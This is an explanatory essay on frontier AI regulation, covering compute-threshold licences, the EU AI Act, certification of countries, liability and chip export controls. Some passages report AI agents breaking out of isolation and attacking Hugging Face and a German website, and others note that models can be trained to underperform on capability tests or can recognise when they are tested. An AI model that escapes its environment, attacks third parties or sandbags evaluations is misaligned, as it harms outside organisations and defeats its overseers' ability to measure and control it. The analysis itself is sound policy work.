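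Next, the company rents 4,000 chips in a data centre. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, which is realistic for a leading chip of 2023, training takes about 43 days. The data centre's operator may rent to the company only if both the company and the project have licences. The operator must also account for all the advanced chips it buys, protect its customers' models from attackers, and report when a customer is training a frontier model. The regulator can compare this report with the company's own, and should have the technical means to check that the training ran on the computers the company named.

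When the model is finished, the regulator controls access to it and may require safeguards against harmful retraining by users and unauthorized copying of the weights.

If a company skips the model's licence, it needs the operator to ignore the violation. The operator would earn only one customer's rent by doing so, while risking the licence on which its whole business depends. In the condition for compliance, the operator's B is therefore small and its S is very large. The scheme's main strength is that the operator has little reason to take part, even though the company might be willing to gamble on a model that could make its fortune.

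But the example thresholds leave a gap. A data centre with 900 chips would need no licence, yet it could train the same model in a little over six months, or a model of just over 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 32 days. Either model would still need a licence, but the data centre's operator would have no duty to report it. Trager and colleagues also foresaw that a company might split its training between several small data centres. They suggested that regulators consider where chips are located and how they are connected, and that total computing speed might be a better measure of a data centre than its number of chips.

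### Why compute thresholds decay

Compute is a convenient threshold because a law can state it as a number and a developer can calculate it before training begins. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models with the capabilities lawmakers had in mind.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and benchmarks (standard tests of ability) on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same tests. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C<sub>0</sub> operations today, it will then take C<sub>0</sub> ÷ 6<sup>t</sup> after t years. The table applies this to a capability that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in late 2023:

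| Date | FLOP needed for the same capability | Thresholds that no longer cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup> | None |
| Late 2024 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | California's 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Late 2025 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Also the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Late 2026 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Also the 10<sup>24</sup> suggested by Trager and colleagues |

The sixfold figure is uncertain, but a lower one would only delay the problem. If efficiency improved threefold a year instead of sixfold, the compute needed for the capability would fall below 10<sup>24</sup> after a little over four years rather than about two and a half.

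On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Under California's SB 53, a model below that figure is not a frontier model, so the law does not require its developer to publish a safety report on release.

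Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. This complicates enforcement because outsiders can't reliably tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. They depend on figures from the developer, which has a reason to keep the total just below the threshold.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because developers' total spending on computing keeps rising. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. Raising it would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but keeping up with efficiency gains would require lowering it.

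### Replacing or repairing the threshold

The simplest remedy is to revise the threshold regularly. Trager and colleagues said in 2023 that their threshold would need adjusting, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators update thresholds and combine them with other measures. The law determines how quickly they can do so. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by a simplified procedure, and can also include a model below the threshold if it considers the model equally risky. In California the legislature would have to amend SB 53, although from 2027 a state department must advise it every year on whether the definitions need updating.

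Another possibility is a moving threshold, such as one-tenth of the compute in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that such a threshold would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would make the regulator's workload predictable. But as the largest training runs grew, the rules would stop covering new models with a given dangerous capability, even though the capability would be no less dangerous and far more people could afford it.

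Capability tests track the actual danger more closely. A law could cover any model that reaches a certain score, and one early suggestion was 1,300 on the SAT, the American college admission test. The regulator would then have to test many models to find out which ones the law covered, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the test while keeping its abilities. Tests also become outdated, although a common scale like the one in the Rosetta Stone paper might let a regulator keep the same standard when it replaces an old test.

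Rules on firms avoid some of these problems. A law could cover every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research or controls more than a certain amount of compute, however little it uses for any one model. Kaplan's statement supports this approach, since he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company's accounts are also easier to audit than a model's abilities. The news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York has opened registration for large frontier developers, which the state's law identifies partly by revenue.

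A rule that applies to companies would be the best starting point, because a big developer could not escape it by making its next model more efficient. It would miss a small company with a very efficient method, and a large company could avoid it by moving risky work to a partner or subsidiary. Regulators could use capability tests to decide which of a regulated company's models need the most attention.

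### Who gains from a licence

Licensing also met more fundamental objections. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, argued that hurried rules might fail to reduce the risks they targeted, or might damage other things people value. The group, based mostly at Stanford University, included Cuéllar, who had called for a registry four months earlier. The two positions are compatible, since the group accepted that "lightweight registration" could support a system for reporting incidents.

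Guha and colleagues were particularly worried that licensing would benefit established companies. A large developer can afford lawyers and testers more easily than a newcomer, so a licensing requirement may protect it from competition. Companies also know more about their technology than officials do and can use this to shape the rules in their own interest, a problem known as regulatory capture. The number of organisations lobbying on AI in the United States rose from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022. Guha and colleagues suspected that some companies supported licences because they feared growing competition.

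Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the danger and suggested subsidies to help small developers comply, waiting periods before officials could work for companies they had regulated, and regular reviews by independent experts.

Later events don't fit well with the suspicion that licences mainly protect the leading companies. If they did, those companies should have kept asking for them as competition grew, but Fortune noted that Altman had lost his enthusiasm for them by May 2025. He may simply have been adapting to a new administration that disliked regulation, so this doesn't prove that he first supported licences for the public's benefit. It does suggest that the companies see licences as a burden as well as a protection from competitors.

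### Open models

Licences are a bigger problem for developers that publish their models' weights. They can't take the weights back if the regulator withdraws the licence, or stop users from removing the safeguards. A licence that required control over retraining, as Trager and colleagues suggested, would in effect ban publishing the weights of any model above the threshold.

This would hinder outside research, because much of what outsiders know about large models comes from studying ones they can download. A registry could also burden university researchers if it demanded too much paperwork. Guha and colleagues thought some dangers were better addressed outside AI regulation, for example by tightening the rules for laboratories that could produce a biological weapon.

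Supporters of licences can reply that a high threshold exempts most open models. This reply weakens if regulators lower the threshold to keep up with gains in efficiency, since licensing would then cover more and more open models. If a model could help someone cause a pandemic, there is a strong reason to examine it before release, because nobody can recall it afterwards. Tighter laboratory rules would still help prevent a pandemic, but they would do nothing about hacking.

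### Weak regulators

A licensing agency needs staff who can judge applications, but according to Guha and colleagues, fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States go to work for the government. They expected an agency to need months or years to write standards, and doubted that the technical knowledge for good ones existed. A new agency might also dispute jurisdiction with the many bodies that already regulate AI in medicine, finance and transport. Guha and colleagues preferred to strengthen those bodies, collect incident reports, and have the government oversee private auditors instead of testing everything itself.

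*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offered a way to start regulating while the regulator is still weak. The law would first impose broad principles, such as requiring frontier systems to be safe and secure. Developers would work out how to meet them, while officials and outside experts watched closely and the government urgently hired more staff. As knowledge improved, the regulator would replace principles with specific rules, such as a set procedure for testing.

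The plan assumes that officials can judge whether a company's precautions are adequate even if they could not have designed them. This is plausible, since a building inspector need not be an architect. But Schuett and colleagues admit that principles cost more to enforce than specific rules. A company accused of an "unsafe" release can argue for years about what the word means, but whether it ran a required test is a matter of fact. The plan therefore makes it easier to start regulating but weakens enforcement in the early years.

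### What governments have adopted

China has come closest to a working licence for language models. Under its Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, a company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials call this a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator's approval before they launch. Baidu received approval before it opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

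The assessments focus on content that is politically forbidden, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful. Under technical guidance from February 2024, companies are to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. China has shown that a state can make AI companies wait for permission, but that permission depends little on the catastrophic risks discussed at Bletchley.

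The EU has chosen something closer to registration. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can proceed without waiting for approval but must assess and reduce the risks, and the Commission can fine it or restrict the model's access to the market.

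In September 2026, opponents in the US Senate blocked an AI bill from Senator Mark Warner. The following month, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite. Safety advocates complained that the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress.

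Anthropic's bill would move the burden of proof from the developer, who carries it under a licensing system, to the government. A licensing authority could have treated METR's doubts about Anthropic's August risk report as a reason to wait for better evidence. Under the bill, the model would stay on the market despite those doubts, because the government would have to prove that a danger is imminent, which it usually can't do when the evidence is so uncertain.

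### How far a licence reaches

A country can enforce a licence against a company that has people, assets or customers there. It can question or prosecute the people, seize the assets and block sales to the customers. American authorities can do all of this to the leading American developers. In most other countries, these developers have only customers and perhaps a local office.

Governments have several ways to enforce their rules on foreign models. The EU requires foreign developers of the most capable general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the Union before selling there, so that the Commission has someone to deal with. China's measures let the internet regulator have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. The Carnegie registry would apply to users, so an American hospital that ran an unregistered foreign model would be breaking American law even if the developer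 had never operated in the country.

These measures do little against a developer that sells nothing and publishes its weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its V3 model in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 chips, using about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The amount of computation and the number of chips both exceed the examples given by Trager and colleagues, so a country with their scheme would have required a licence for the model and for the data centre. But only China could have refused those licences before training. The United States could have punished American companies for using V3, but individuals could have kept running it at home largely unnoticed.

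This gap would matter much less if Chinese regulators applied the same standard as American ones, which is why Trager and colleagues wanted an international body to certify each country's regulation.

### Paying for harm afterwards

Under liability law, a court decides after harm has occurred whether the developer was responsible, which requires no compute threshold and no agency that understands every new model. Usually the claimant has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, which many countries apply to some especially dangerous activities, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Either way, a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, including ones that no regulator has thought of.

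Liability gives developers less incentive to take precautions when the possible damage exceeds their wealth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion plans a release with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society would gain if the company spent $500 million to remove the risk. But the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. A government could narrow the gap by requiring developers to carry insurance, as the United States does for nuclear power stations, but no insurer could cover the worst disasters.

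Victims may also find it hard to show which model hurt them, or who changed it after release. Trager and colleagues noted that under existing American law it may be difficult even to establish the right to sue over many possible harms. They wanted new laws, alongside licences, to penalise developers who broke standards of responsible development and release. A government could use these laws before a disaster occurred.

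California has sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The lawsuit is an early test of liability for frontier AI.

The state has some unusual advantages besides having OpenAI's headquarters on its territory. The company has admitted that its agents broke in, which settles the usual dispute over whose model it was. Its account also describes warnings in May and June, which should help the state argue that OpenAI could have foreseen trouble. OpenAI can answer that it meant to isolate the agents and that nobody expected them to attack a real company.

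The penalty is harder to predict. The attack did not kill or injure anyone, so compensation for the damage might be small for a company of OpenAI's size. An order to change how it tests models could matter more. Even before a judgment, the suit shows that liability can cover accidents that a more specific law leaves out. Californian officials had decided that the break-in fell below the threshold for a compulsory incident report, but the state could still take the company to court. However, the state sued four months after the attack, and a final judgment could take years.

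Few victims abroad would be as well placed as the owner of the German website that OpenAI's agents took over, who could probably sue in Germany, where the harm occurred. If the owner won and OpenAI refused to pay, the owner could ask a Californian court to collect the money, because California generally enforces foreign judgments for compensation, though not foreign fines. A private claim for damages may therefore be easier to enforce abroad than a regulator's fine.

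An American with a claim against a Chinese developer would have a much harder time. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts have enforced a few American ones, beginning with a case in Wuhan in 2017, but a claimant can't count on it, least of all against a company that the Chinese government considers important. The claimant could look for property that the developer owns in the United States or a friendly third country, but a developer that only publishes weights may have none there.

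## Certifying countries and restricting trade

A government that cannot license or sue a foreign developer can still close its market to the developer's products. In August 2023 Trager and colleagues proposed using this power through an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would judge how well each country regulated frontier AI. Its members would restrict trade with countries that fell short. The group called this jurisdictional certification because the IAIO would approve a country's regulation and leave individual companies and models to that country's own regulator.

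### The proposal step by step

Countries with leading AI companies would first set up their own regulators, share what they learned and lend experts to governments that wanted similar ones. A group of like-minded countries would then found the IAIO. The IAIO and national regulators would together write minimum standards for data centres, AI companies and the countries that oversee them. The standards might, for example, require every country to issue the three licences described in the previous section.

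The IAIO would next check whether each country that wanted a certificate had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. A small country could save the cost of a specialised agency by asking the IAIO to inspect its companies, but it would still have to punish offenders itself.

Certified countries would then change their trade laws to allow the import or sale of an AI product only if its supply chain ran entirely through certified countries. They would also refuse to export AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified ones. Countries that jointly control exports of missile technology and chemical-weapon ingredients already have a "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer refused by one member from buying from another. The group thought that AI exporters could adopt the same policy.

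A foreign inspector who sees enough of a model to judge its safety may also learn how to copy it. The IAIO would therefore normally leave inspections of companies to national regulators, which would act as a "firewall" to protect the companies' secrets. This makes the plan easier for the leading countries to accept than an agency with its own inspectors, but it makes violations harder to detect. If American officials overlooked a violation by an American company, the IAIO would normally have to detect their failure without inspecting the company itself.

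Even writing the standards could reveal secrets. To set a sensible compute threshold, the IAIO would need to know how efficient the best training methods had become, and a developer with a new method would not want its rivals to learn about it. A country could recommend a threshold without explaining it, but other countries would then have less reason to accept it.

Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major powers could start the scheme, because their trade policies would give other countries a reason to join. The full group wanted a summit to set milestones, and wanted governments to agree on the structure within six months. They had a precedent in the Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the International Civil Aviation Organisation after about a month of talks between 52 governments. The Bletchley Declaration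 did not mention the idea, and by December 2026 no government had founded an IAIO.

### Enforcement by default

Under most international agreements, a country that punishes another for breaking the rules gives up useful imports or loses sales, while every member benefits, so each member would rather leave the punishment to the others. Trager and colleagues proposed that a country should have to impose the trade restrictions in order to be certified.

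Suppose a country loses its certificate, but a neighbour wants to keep buying its cheap AI services. If the trade restrictions were optional, the neighbour could do nothing. If they were a condition of certification, the neighbour's law would already ban the imports. To keep buying, it would have to change that law and risk losing its own certificate and its access to every other member's market. Requiring the restrictions therefore raises q in the condition for compliance, where q is the chance that a sanction follows once others have established the breach.

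Somebody still has to decide to withdraw the first country's certificate. Trager and colleagues suggested that the IAIO might reserve seats on its board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, which might otherwise refuse to join. Those countries would then help judge their own conduct.

The same rule could make the scheme collapse faster, because if a large market left, the remaining members would have to restrict trade with it. For example, if a member's AI companies earned 20 in the departing market and 15 in all the other member countries together, they would keep the 15 if their country stayed and the 20 if it left too. Its departure would make certification less valuable to the remaining members, which might persuade another to leave. Trager and colleagues thought that the exit of a few key markets might set off such a cascade. The scheme might then revert to optional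 restrictions, if it survived at all.

### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO on three existing organisations. One of these, the International Civil Aviation Organization, is a UN agency that audits how well each country oversees its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. It cannot ground a plane, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from the United States if the country falls short of the UN agency's standards. China and the European Union have related policies.

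The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits countries in a similar way. Ports may detain or turn away ships from a country that does not meet IMO standards. Ships from other countries may also face inspections and delays if they have called at that country's ports, so the penalty also affects the country's customers.

The number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better aircraft and navigation probably explain much of the decline, so it is weak evidence that the audits work. Planes and ships are also easier to control than AI, because they have to arrive at an airport or port where officials can stop them. Countries also have less temptation to cheat on aviation safety, because unsafe airliners don't give them a lead over their rivals.

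Dirty money is a closer parallel to software, because it crosses borders electronically and its owners disguise where it came from. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, makes 40 recommendations for fighting money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It puts countries with weak controls on a grey or black list, and foreign banks then become more cautious about doing business with them. In 2022 FATF had only 39 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions had committed to its recommendations.

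FATF (2022) reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put the recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012. Its findings on how well those laws worked were much less encouraging:

| What FATF and its regional partners assessed | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| Has satisfactory laws and regulations overall | 76% |
| Has adequate laws for revealing who really owns a company | 52% |
| Supervises banks and other businesses effectively | 10% |
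| Is substantially effective at revealing who owns a company | 9% |
| Has businesses that are more than moderately effective at preventing money laundering | 3% |

FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach to passing laws and that authorities recovered only a tiny fraction of criminal proceeds. Trager and colleagues cited the rise to 76% as a success, but added in a footnote that trends in money laundering are inherently hard to assess.

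AI certification could easily produce the same gap between laws and results. A parliament can copy a template law in a few months, but a regulator needs staff with rare skills and years of practice to judge frontier models. Trager and colleagues wanted the IAIO to assess results as well as laws, as FATF does by checking 11 outcomes. This would reveal which laws have little effect, but judging by FATF's figures, countries may not fix the problem quickly.

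FATF has also been reluctant to use its strongest penalty against a major power. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but did not put the country on its blacklist with Iran and North Korea.

### Which treaties work

Trager and colleagues supported the use of trade penalties by citing a 2022 study of international treaties led by Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law. Hoffman's team searched 11 databases and sorted through 24,096 records, according to his account for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, converted the results to a common scale and statistically combined those from the 82 higher-quality studies.

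*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that most treaties failed to produce their intended effects and that only those on trade and finance consistently succeeded. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable benefit. In those fields, the only design choice that seemed to help was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference, which is discouraging for the many AI measures that rely on them.

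Trager and colleagues read the study as showing that agreements with a trade component are much more likely to work. The study supports this only indirectly, because countries that sign a trade treaty usually want the trade itself, whereas the IAIO would use the loss of trade to make countries do something else. The result for enforcement mechanisms is more relevant, and the result for maritime treaties is awkward for the IAIO proposal, which borrows from shipping.

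The study is also limited because governments choose which treaties to join, so researchers can't easily tell what would have happened without one. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may look ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously enough. They report that treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects, perhaps because large groups weaken a text to reach consensus. This favours starting an IAIO with a few countries.

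### When exclusion deters

Exclusion from certified markets deters a country from having lax rules only if the country would lose more from exclusion than it would gain from the rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's AI companies earn 60 abroad and that lax rules would bring them an extra 15. Exclusion would cost the country more than 15 only if more than a quarter of those foreign earnings came from certified markets.

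| Sales abroad | Share in certified markets | Cost of exclusion | Gain from lax rules | Does exclusion deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 12 | 15 | No |
| 60 | 25% | 15 | 15 | The country breaks even |
| 60 | 50% | 30 | 15 | Yes |
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 15 | No |

A country that earns only 10 abroad will choose lax rules even if every other country joins the scheme. The table also assumes that exclusion is certain. If a country with lax rules has only a 50% chance of losing its certificate, the country with sales of 60 complies only if more than half of those sales go to certified markets.

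Withholding chips can add enough pressure to make a country with few foreign sales comply. If the country with sales of 10 would lose another 8 without access to chips, exclusion from every market would cost it 18 in total, and it would comply.

The United States has more in common with the first country. Its AI companies sell all over the world, so losing Europe and much of Asia would hurt them badly. But in 2026 the strongest public models are American, and countries that excluded them would have to use weaker ones and could expect retaliation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A threat to withhold chips from the United States would not be very credible either. Making the chips that Nvidia designs requires Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, but the Netherlands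 and Taiwan depend on American military protection.

China looks more like the second country, at least for AI services. Its developers earn most of their money at home and publish the weights of many of their best models for free, so a ban on Chinese AI services would cost China little. It would cost far more if it also covered cars, phones and machines that contain AI or were made with its help, since China exports more than $3 trillion of goods a year. But importing countries would suffer too, and China could expect them to hesitate to impose such a ban.

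The threat to withhold chips is also weaker against China because the United States already restricts sales of its best ones. The sanction, S, is the difference between how others treat a country with a certificate and without one. If China would not get the chips either way, withholding them adds nothing to S. Trager and colleagues thought that certification would probably be necessary for chip exports but not sufficient. To influence China, the United States would have to promise to ease its controls somewhat if China were certified.

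### Trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) generally forbids its members to discriminate against one another's products. It allows exceptions for measures that protect life and health, and for measures a country considers necessary for its essential security. Lawyers debate whether, and how far, these rules apply to AI. Trager and colleagues assumed that they do, and thought the proposed restrictions would be compatible with them.

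The restrictions might still have to pass a "necessity test". A WTO panel would weigh how important the protected interest is, how much the measure helps protect it, and how much it restricts trade. The panel would also ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Preventing a catastrophe easily qualifies as an important interest. Trager and colleagues expected restrictions based on agreed international standards to pass the whole test if they actually reduced the risks.

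A ban on AI products from uncertified countries may be harder to defend than its proponents suggested. A developer in an uncertified country could offer its model for independent testing, which would restrict trade much less than banning all of that country's AI products. A government defending the ban would have to show that testing cannot replace good supervision during development. It could point out that models often recognise tests and that testers may miss rare but dangerous behaviour.

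A country that excluded foreign AI for lax safety while tolerating the same practices at home could also lose a WTO dispute. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that an American ban on online gambling, which Antigua had challenged, could be necessary to protect public morals. But the United States lost because it had not shown that it applied the ban equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races.

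Losing a WTO case might not matter much, however, because a country that loses before a panel can often stall the case by appealing. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges. Members of a certification scheme are therefore freer to impose restrictions, but a country they exclude unfairly has little recourse.

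### Finding the AI inside a product

A customs officer can see that a container holds cars, but not which AI models the manufacturer used to design them. Software often does not pass through customs. Suppose a Polish company sells a scheduling app that sends its users' questions to a service in Singapore. The service runs a model that it downloaded from an uncertified country, retrained and renamed. The app's buyers cannot tell, and the Polish company may not know either.

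Trager and colleagues compared the problem to tracing responsibly harvested timber, which looks like any other timber once it reaches the market. The Forest Stewardship Council deals with this by certifying every company that handles the wood. For digital goods, similar records could show who owns a file and whether anyone has altered it. This works only if the companies in the chain keep honest records, since any of them could strip out the information before selling the model on. The group acknowledged that software is harder to control than physical goods and expected that governments would need to develop their export controls further.

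The place of training can be ambiguous too. A company from an uncertified country might rent a data centre in a certified one, train its model there and argue that the model qualifies for sale.

A government could require big software sellers and cloud companies to declare which models they use, and fine them for false declarations. These companies have assets and reputations to lose, so this would probably cover most commercial use. It would miss people who download a model and run it on their own computers.

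### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union already makes access to its market depend on safety rules, but it applies them to companies rather than countries. Its AI Act covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. A developer can sell there if it shows that it follows the rules, whether its home country regulates AI well or badly.

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework, along with a report on each new model by the time it goes on sale. They must consider at least four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.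 The deadline for a first report on a serious incident is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but unlike the White House commitments, the code is backed by legal duties that bind companies whether or not they sign. A company that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

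These duties began in August 2025 but became enforceable only on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to investigate companies, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now demand documents and access models, including their source code, to evaluate them. Refusing an information request is itself punishable (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

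The maximum fine under the EU AI Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to law firm WSGR's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €30 billion could pay up to €900 million, so a one in ten chance of the full fine would mean an expected cost of €90 million. By comparison, California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost a developer more than the fine.

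The Commission's first hard case was the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, announced requests for information to the developers of the most advanced models worldwide. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers ran their models in environments the models could not escape. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

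Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

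It is uncertain whether the Act covers these accidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same question. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the break-ins. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

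The text of the Act partly supports each side. It requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's "development", which suggests that danger before release matters. Its research exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition. The exemption may also apply differently to models that were already on sale. If the lawyers' broad reading prevails, the Commission will have much less power over dangerous experiments than over dangerous products.

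A developer can also avoid the Act by staying out of the European market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new version of its Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Such a decision does not protect Europeans from an attacker who uses the model elsewhere.

### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the United States had already restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, but mainly to slow China's military progress rather than to enforce AI safety rules. China could not regain access by passing a strict AI safety law, whereas a certification scheme would have to offer chips in return for compliance.

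The closest American policy to such an offer was a January 2025 rule in which the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies faced few limits, most other countries faced caps that could be loosened if buyers met security requirements, and China remained largely cut off. These requirements were mainly meant to protect chips and model weights from theft or diversion. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

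Chips are a good target for controls because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. The United States persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of chipmaking machines in 2023, so China could not simply turn to other suppliers. But exporters keep adapting to the rules. Nvidia designed the H800, which has slower connections to other chips, to stay within the 2022 export limits. The United States restricted the H800 in 2023, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on H800s.

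Smugglers weaken the controls further, often by sending chips through companies in third countries. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smuggling was taking place, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. He said Nvidia had complied with the controls. Technical methods for tracking chips, discussed in the next section, could make smuggling easier to detect.

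American policy has also been inconsistent. On 8 December 2025 the Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The same day, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. If governments treated safety sanctions this way, a country that expected to be excluded might reasonably hope to pay to avoid it.

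The controls have limited China's computing power without stopping its progress. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient, but they are already useful for running models. DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026).

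The threat to withhold chips from China becomes less useful as Huawei becomes able to make more of them, because China will lose less if foreign suppliers refuse to sell. The American export controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. A threat to cut China off over lax safety rules would have been stronger before October 2022, when China still depended on American chips and could buy them freely.

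On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not giving foreigners access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

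The draft could let Chinese officials stop a company from publishing a dangerous model's weights, which no foreign regulator can do. How much this improved safety would depend on whether officials tested models for such dangers before licensing them, and whether they refused to license a dangerous model even when its release would benefit Chinese industry. Other countries would have no right to check whether officials did either of these things.

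## Monitoring computing power

A government may be able to check how another country uses its chips even if it cannot check how carefully that country's officials test models. In 2023 researchers focused on computing power because it is the most physical input to frontier AI. Anyone can copy code and data in minutes, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Inspectors can count these chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling.

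The small number of chipmakers, which makes export controls possible, also makes monitoring easier. Shavit (2023) estimated in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that fewer than two dozen factories could produce chips for efficient training. A country that wanted a large secret stock of chips would have to divert them from one of these factories or build its own factory, and other countries might notice it buying the equipment.

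### Shavit's design

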